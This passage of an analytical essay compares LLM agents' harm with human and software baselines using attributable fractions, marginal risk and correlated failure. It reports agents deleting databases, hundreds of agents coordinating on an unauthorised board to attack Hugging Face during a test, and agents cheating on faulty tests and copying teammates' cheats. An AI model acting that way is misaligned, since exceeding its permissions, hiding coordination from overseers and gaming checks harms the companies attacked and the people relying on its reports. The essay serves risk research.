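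Only the averages add up to the excess. A factor's effect when it is changed last is the amount the company would save by returning that factor to the engineers' level and leaving the other two alone. These effects add up to $520,000, more than the agent's entire $300,000 of harm, because many losses are included in more than one of them.

The calculation uses combinations that nobody has observed, such as engineers who make 10,000 changes at their usual error rate. Mei and Lin warn that every such combination must be possible and meaningful. Engineers with five times their normal work might make more errors, so the company would need to assume more engineers or a higher error rate. If two factors cannot vary separately, Mei and Lin advise treating them as one.

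The number of combinations also doubles with each added factor. Three factors give eight combinations, six of which mix the agent's figures with the engineers'. Ten factors give 1,022 such mixtures. Calculating them all is easy when each needs only a multiplication, but running an experiment for each soon becomes impractical as factors are added.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

The averaging method makes the shares add up to 100%. Shares that measure how much harm each change would prevent by itself usually overlap, so they can total more than 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 each year. They would have 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases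 and alcohol for 67%. These shares total 142% because some cases require both smoking and alcohol.

An agent and a hazard can combine in the same way. These invented figures are harmful deletions per 1,000 tasks:

| Who does the task | Hazard present | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 1 |
| Careful engineers | 2 | 0 |

Removing the hazard would prevent 19 of the agent's 20 deletions, or 95%. Giving the work to careful engineers would prevent 18, or 90%. Doing both would prevent all 20. At least 17 of the 20 required both the agent and the hazard, assuming that neither ever prevents a deletion.

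Wang and colleagues' experiments come close to this pattern. Removing the hazard lowered GPT-5.6-luna's harm rate by 99%. Replacing the model with a careful script lowers it by 100%, because the script is designed to avoid the harm. Requiring a simulated user to confirm actions also ended all the harm in the replications where the researchers tried it, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

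Causes also overlapped within single sessions. Wang and colleagues repeated the first harmful step of 208 sessions, changing one thing at a time, and counted that thing as a cause if the change at least halved the harm. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions and more than one in 62 of these. Their counts for the separate causes add up to 207, so expressing each count as a share of the 118 sessions would give a total of 175%.

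Amazon's argument that access control, not AI autonomy, caused the Kiro interruption assumes that causes do not overlap. Rothman and Greenland describe a similar mistake in a dispute over a 1970s paper that attributed up to 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. But one case of cancer can have several causes, so those shares do not limit the share due to work.

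The apparent main cause of an outcome can depend on which cases an observer compares. Some strains of chicken develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. As Rothman and Greenland explain, a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that diet causes the yellow legs. Similarly, a researcher who tests many models in one environment will tend to blame the model for harm, while one who tests a single model in many environments will tend to blame the hazards in those environments.

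Overlap becomes a practical problem when two companies have to pay for the same loss. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) suggest separating the losses that needed only one cause from those that needed both. In the example, 2 of the 20 deletions (10%) needed only the hazard, 1 (5%) needed only the agent, and 17 (85%) needed both. If a hosting company created the hazard and another company supplied the agent, the hosting company would pay for its 10% plus some share of the 85%, so its bill could be anywhere from 10% to 95% of the loss.

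The deletion rates cannot determine that proportion. Greenland and Robins call this "a legal rather than a scientific problem", and add that the law need not split the joint part equally. When they wrote, smokers who developed lung cancer after working with asbestos usually received full compensation from whoever was responsible for the asbestos.

### Which properties count against which baseline

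A feature that the agent shares with the baseline cannot by itself explain why the agent did more harm, so the features that could explain the excess depend on which baseline is used.

| Feature | Do engineers share it? | Do scripts share it? | Agent-specific when compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at machine speed | No | Yes | Engineers |
| Runs as many identical copies | No | Yes | Engineers |
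| Has no personal stake | No | Yes | Engineers |
| Chooses its own means | Yes | No | Scripts |
| Can lose earlier instructions | Yes, by forgetting | No | Scripts |
| Chooses its own means, at machine speed, in many identical copies | No | No | Both |
| Has broad permissions | Yes, if they have the same access | Yes, if they have the same access | Neither |

The agent's speed might therefore explain why it made 2 more deletions than the engineers, but probably not why it made 5 more than the script. Those 5 might be due to the agent choosing its own means, which probably doesn't explain the difference from the engineers.

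The combination of features matters because people and scripts each have a safeguard that the agent lacks. An engineer who wrongly decides that a faulty environment needs rebuilding will delete one environment, and will probably hear about the mistake before deleting another. A script could delete a hundred in a minute, but only by following a written rule that a colleague could have read and tested. A hundred copies of an agent could all make the engineer's mistake on the same morning, with no written rule for anyone to review beforehand.

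Some of these features are easy to test. A company could make the agent wait between commands so that it worked at an engineer's pace. If it still deleted 6 databases per 10,000 changes, speed would not explain its error rate, although it could explain the larger volume of changes or the higher cost of each deletion. The company could divide the work among several different models to test the effect of using identical copies. It could also restrict the agent to a list of approved steps, which would remove much of its freedom to choose how to do a task.

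Some combinations of features can't be tested, since no engineer can work at an agent's speed. Dividing all of the excess harm among the features would require testing those combinations, so percentages like "40% due to speed" would usually be guesswork.

### The agent's part in a single deletion

If the log shows that the agent chose to delete a customer's database and sent the command, the agent caused that loss. The same applies to each of the 6 deletions. The attributable fraction of 33% is therefore not the probability that the agent caused a particular customer's loss.

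The customer may instead want to know whether an engineer doing the same task would also have deleted the database. The totals of 6 and 4 are not enough to answer this either. For a customer chosen at random from the 6 whose databases the agent deleted, the chance that an engineer would have spared the database ranges from 33%, if the engineers' 4 deletions would all have happened on the same tasks as the agent's, to 100%, if they would all have happened on different tasks. The attributable fraction is only the lower limit of this range.

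Greenland and Robins make this point with a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The *excess fraction*, which is calculated in the same way as the attributable fraction here, is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The radiation might have caused 6 new cases and had nothing to do with the other 18, in which case it contributed to 25% of the cases. But it might instead have made all 24 cases begin five years early, bringing 6 of them into the 20-year period, in which case it contributed to every case. Both possibilities give the same totals, so studying a larger group of soldiers would not show which is true.

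The distinction could decide a lawsuit. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would give full compensation only when the probability that an exposure caused the illness is above 50%. A court that used the excess fraction as that probability would deny full compensation to all 24 soldiers, even if the radiation had harmed every one of them. Under a similar rule for agents, the customer would lose if the court used the 33% from the comparison with engineers and win if it used the 83% from the comparison with a script.

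If the loss can happen only once, the fraction also depends on how long the comparison runs. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of rabies in people born in 1860. Rabies killed everyone who developed symptoms, but after 120 years the excess fraction is zero, because they would all have died by then anyway.

An old archive with no backup is a less extreme case. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of deleting it in any year and engineers have a 10% chance. The attributable fraction is 80% after one year, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty. The agent's yearly risk stays the same, but the longer the period, the more likely it is that the engineers would have deleted the archive too. Greenland and Robins recommend measuring lost time directly when timing matters. On these figures, the archive lasts an average of 2 years with the agent and 10 with the engineers.

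### How many changes a comparison needs

The calculations so far treat 6 and 4 deletions per 10,000 changes as known rates. If a company estimated these rates by counting 6 deletions by its agent and 4 by its engineers, in 10,000 changes each, the estimates would be very uncertain. If the agent and the engineers had the same error rate, 10 deletions would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 4 about 75% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the attributable fraction runs from about −136% to 81%, so the company could not tell whether the agent was much worse than its engineers or much better.

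A standard formula gives the number of changes that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rare error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

changes per group = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the agent makes 6 deletions per 10,000 changes and the engineers make 4, comparing them takes about 196,000 changes each. The agent would need almost 20 years to make that many at 10,000 a year, and the engineers would need 98 years at 2,000 a year. Even then, if the counts matched the expected values of about 118 deletions for the agent and 78 for the engineers, the interval for the fraction of the harm due to the agent would run from 11% to 50%. Comparing the agent with the script takes only about 22,000 changes each, because their rates of 6 and 1 per 10,000 are further apart.

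A company can get an answer sooner by studying only situations where harm is likely. Suppose all the deletions happen when a change meets a particular hazard, and one change in 1,000 meets it. In 10,000 changes the hazard comes up 10 times, so the agent deletes something in 60% of these situations and the engineers in 40%. Telling those two rates apart takes just under 100 sessions per group. The attributable fraction is still 33%, provided agents and engineers meet the hazard equally often in their daily work.

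The result applies only where the hazard is equally common. Greenland and Robins make a similar point about phenylketonuria, an inherited condition. It can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little of it, the share of disability due to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, at a company that has removed the hazard, neither the agent nor the engineers would delete anything in this way.

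## Comparing when the harm would be catastrophic

Attributable fractions are calculated from counts of harmful events. A catastrophe here is an event that kills thousands of people or destroys tens of billions of dollars, and no LLM agent has caused one. A count of zero sets only a very loose upper limit on the rate. If agents make 10 million changes to live systems without a catastrophe, the 95% formula used for the Kiro reconstruction gives a highest plausible rate of about 1 in 2.6 million. At that rate, a billion changes would cause 384 catastrophes.

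The average harm in ordinary work is also a poor guide. In the earlier invented example, an agent's deletions cost $300,000 over 10,000 changes, or $30 per change. Suppose each change also carried a 1 in 100 million chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected harm would rise by $100 to $130 per change, but the company would probably still report $30, because there is about a 90% chance that the loss would not occur even once in 10 million changes.

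Ordinary tasks may also contain no opportunity for a catastrophe, just as Summer Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model's total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, but that comparisons can still be meaningful.

### Comparing the steps of a scenario

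In one such comparison, an analyst takes a particular chain of events and asks whether a person, an organised group or a conventional program could also have carried out each step, at what cost and how fast. The answers show where an agent would make a difference, though they do not give a harm rate. Cost and speed matter because far more people could organise an attack that takes a single person a weekend than one that takes 50 specialists a year.

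A catastrophe usually needs every step to succeed, so the hardest step matters most. In an invented example, an attack has three steps, and a small criminal group has a 50% chance of completing each of the first two and a 1% chance of completing the last. Its overall chance is 0.25%. An agent with the same chance at each of the first two steps but a 20% chance at the last would succeed 5% of the time. So 95% of the agent's risk is in excess of the group's, even though the group matches it on two of the three steps.

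The analyst should define the scenario by its harm rather than its method. "A thousand agents conspire to shut down a hospital network" has no human baseline, because the description requires agents. Defining the scenario as "a hospital network goes down for a week" allows a comparison with humans, since people could cause the same outage by other means.

### A worm, a faulty update and an insider

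In June 2017, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, copying itself from computer to computer and making their data unreadable. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

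NotPetya spread without a person directing each infection, so it already combined machine speed with many copies. But it used the same few built-in methods everywhere, so it could not infect computers those methods didn't reach. An AI agent might look for another method if its first ones failed.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The update did nothing more once a machine had crashed, but an agent that broke a system while trying to fix it might keep acting, and undo the engineers' repairs because it misidentified them as the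 fault.

A human insider can choose and adapt in this way. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing out unauthorised bets by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them behind fictitious trades. Kerviel had worked in the department that processed trades, so he knew the bank's controls. He built up the positions over more than a year at a single bank, whereas an agent with the same access and disposition could run at many banks at once.

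| Case | Estimated loss | What it had | What an agent might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | More than $10 billion | Speed and many copies | Finding new methods when the old ones fail |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion, large American companies only | Access to millions of machines at once | Further actions after the first failure |
| Kerviel | €4.9 billion | Access, knowledge and judgement | Speed and many copies |

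People and ordinary software can therefore cause losses in the billions, so the baseline for such losses without LLM agents is not zero. But these cases, like the outages described earlier, do not show how often such losses happen.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these differences. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent took over from the board's founder and assigned jobs to the others. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

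No person seems to have directed the hack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". But people had supplied part of the aim. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had explicitly told the model to pursue advanced attacks as part of the test. The agents' own contribution was to use such attacks on a real company.

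A human team could have matched much of this. At one action a minute, the attack's roughly 17,600 actions would take 293 hours, or about 15 people working eight hours a day for two and a half days. That count, reported by The Decoder, comes from Hugging Face's own analysis, so it may leave out work the agents did elsewhere. The agents averaged fewer than 60 messages each in a week, a rate many offices would exceed. Human groups also divide up work and hand it to successors.

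Human operators would find the recruitment harder to match. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds later joined the attack within hours. Hiring 700 specialists for a week at $60 an hour would cost about $1.7 million, which a government could afford. But somebody would have to find them, and some would surely refuse to break into an innocent company, or would warn it.

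| Part of the incident | Could a human team match it? | Could a worm match it? |
|---|---|---|
| 17,600 actions in two and a half days | Yes, with about 15 people | Yes |
| Hundreds of participants within hours | Only with long preparation | Yes, by copying itself |
| Nobody directing the attack | Unlikely at this size | Yes, after its release |
| Choosing a target that nobody had assigned | Yes | No |
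| Dividing new work through a shared channel | Yes | Only as its authors had planned |

A human team or a worm could match each part of the attack, but neither could match all of it, because only agents combine the properties in the earlier table. The most important difference may be intention. A human team breaks into a company because somebody wants it to, and a worm exists because somebody wrote it, whereas OpenAI was running a test. An organisation that would never attack anyone could therefore set off this kind of attack by accident, and the human baseline for such accidents is close to zero.

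The damage was far from catastrophic, and the outside evidence is limited. Greenblatt and the other investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach.

Greenblatt also reports that the main model in the attack was an internal one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The 700 agents that joined were therefore mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so their decisions to join were much less independent than those of 700 people would be.

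### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether one agent's misconduct makes others more likely to misbehave. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests. An agent could fail honestly, report the fault, or cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and counted 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running GPT-5.6-luna.

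When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that gap could arise because certain problems are easy for every agent to cheat on, so Vaid also planted varying numbers of cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that statement by itself led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

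Catching the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. They may have treated the record as a source of working methods, regardless of how it was labeled. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating depends on the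 task as well as the neighbours.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a programming exercise hurts nobody. The results suggest that agents' failures may not be independent, but they do not show that agents would spread something dangerous as readily.

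Several agents may fail at once because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as Wang and colleagues' repeated sessions suggested. Vaid adds that an agent that would have behaved well alone may also fail after seeing a teammate fail.

### Why correlation matters when the average stays the same

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of a harmful failure on any given day. The company should expect one failure a day whether or not the failures are related, but the chance of many failures on the same day depends heavily on how they are related. In the middle row of this table, a situation that confuses the agents comes up on 2% of days, and each agent has a 50% chance of failing on those days.

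| How the failures are related | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| Shared trigger on 2% of days | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| All 100 agents fail together or not at all | 1 | 1% | 1% |

If each failure costs $10,000 and does no further damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a day in every row. But many failures at once often do more damage than the same number spread over time, because backups run out and the staff cannot repair everything. Suppose ten or more failures in a day also shut down the company at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is still about $10,000 a day if the agents fail independently, but it rises to $110,000 if they all fail together.

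Correlation also makes the agents look safer for longer. If they fail together or not at all, the company has a 74% chance of getting through a month without a failure, whereas a clean month is practically impossible if they fail independently. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fleet of identical agents than for a team of engineers with the same average error rate.

Whether correlated failure counts against agents again depends on the baseline. Conventional software failures can be even more correlated, as when the CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines for the same reason. Engineers' mistakes are less correlated, though engineers share instructions and training, and a bad procedure can mislead all of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that many applications now depend on the same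 underlying model, which researchers suspect could make them fail together. A company can reduce that risk by using several models, although Vaid's results suggest that a failure could still spread from one to another through a shared record.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues are better known for the idea of *marginal risk*. They wrote about models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Critics had warned that criminals would use such models for fraud, hacking or biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk these models add to what already exists with closed models or older technology such as web search. Marginal risk therefore applies the idea of excess harm to harm that may not have happened yet.

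Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents evidence of the risk that the new models add, assesses how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

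They also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because the models let people without expertise make images of a particular person, and defences were weak.

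The judgement about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way. The agents at Hugging Face ran on closed models, so their actions do not contradict that finding, but anyone using the framework today would have to update the description of the existing risk.

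The framework has other limits when the harm would be catastrophic. Kapoor and colleagues exclude scenarios in which AI systems take control, and they acknowledge that the framework covers only known kinds of risk. An analyst in 2024, for example, could hardly have listed as a threat a secret message board used by agents taking a test. The framework also does not weigh risks against benefits.

Others have since applied the idea beyond open models. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) use it to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the correct answers. That process is a baseline similar to the human and software baselines used for agent incidents. AI developers have also applied the idea to their own releases. Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, refer to risk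 relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

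Under Meta's version, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test, and it fails here as it did when the engineer was about to run the same command as the agent. If two companies release equally dangerous models, the catastrophe could occur without either one, so neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

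### When the baseline drifts

A baseline that includes the AI systems already in use rises as those systems become more dangerous. Suppose a developer accepts any new agent that adds no more than 10% to the risk posed by the last one. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of it and adds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

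A moving baseline does not have to let risk accumulate. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous overall than the best existing ones. Applied to agents, that rule would keep the risk of each new system level or lower it. The total risk could still grow with the number of systems in use. If one agent system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a company adds another with the same, independent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe nearly doubles, even though the second system is no more dangerous than the first.

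*marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that one developer's share of the risk is small only compared with the rest. There are only about three to ten leading developers, so each one's share would naively be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 10%, each share would be between 1% and about 3%. The essay also argues that reasoning from marginal risk discourages developers from agreeing not to build dangerous systems at all.

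The usual remedy is to compare every new system with a fixed date, such as the technology of 2023. In the example of the ten releases, the increase for the last agent would then be about 160% instead of 10%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in June 2025 that fixed standards are consistent and clear, but cautioned that they could hold a developer back if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. This concern about competition does not make the increase any smaller.

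A developer can report both comparisons. The previous system is the right baseline for measuring what one release adds, and a baseline from a fixed date shows how much the total has changed since then. Anthropic appears to have gone some way towards this. Its 2023 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, and an October 2024 update made that exception much broader, according to Williams and colleagues. But its 2026 policy also requires regular reports on the overall risk, including cases where its own models add little to it, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

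A fixed date also creates a practical problem, because somebody has to know what the world was like then. Defences change along with attacks, so a 2023 baseline means 2023 tools used against 2023 defences. Combining the old tools with today's defences would compare the new agent with a world that never existed. Human baselines are especially easy to lose. Once agents have done a job for five years, few people may remember how often engineers failed at it or how quickly they noticed, so a company that wants today's engineers as its baseline has to measure their work while they are still doing it.
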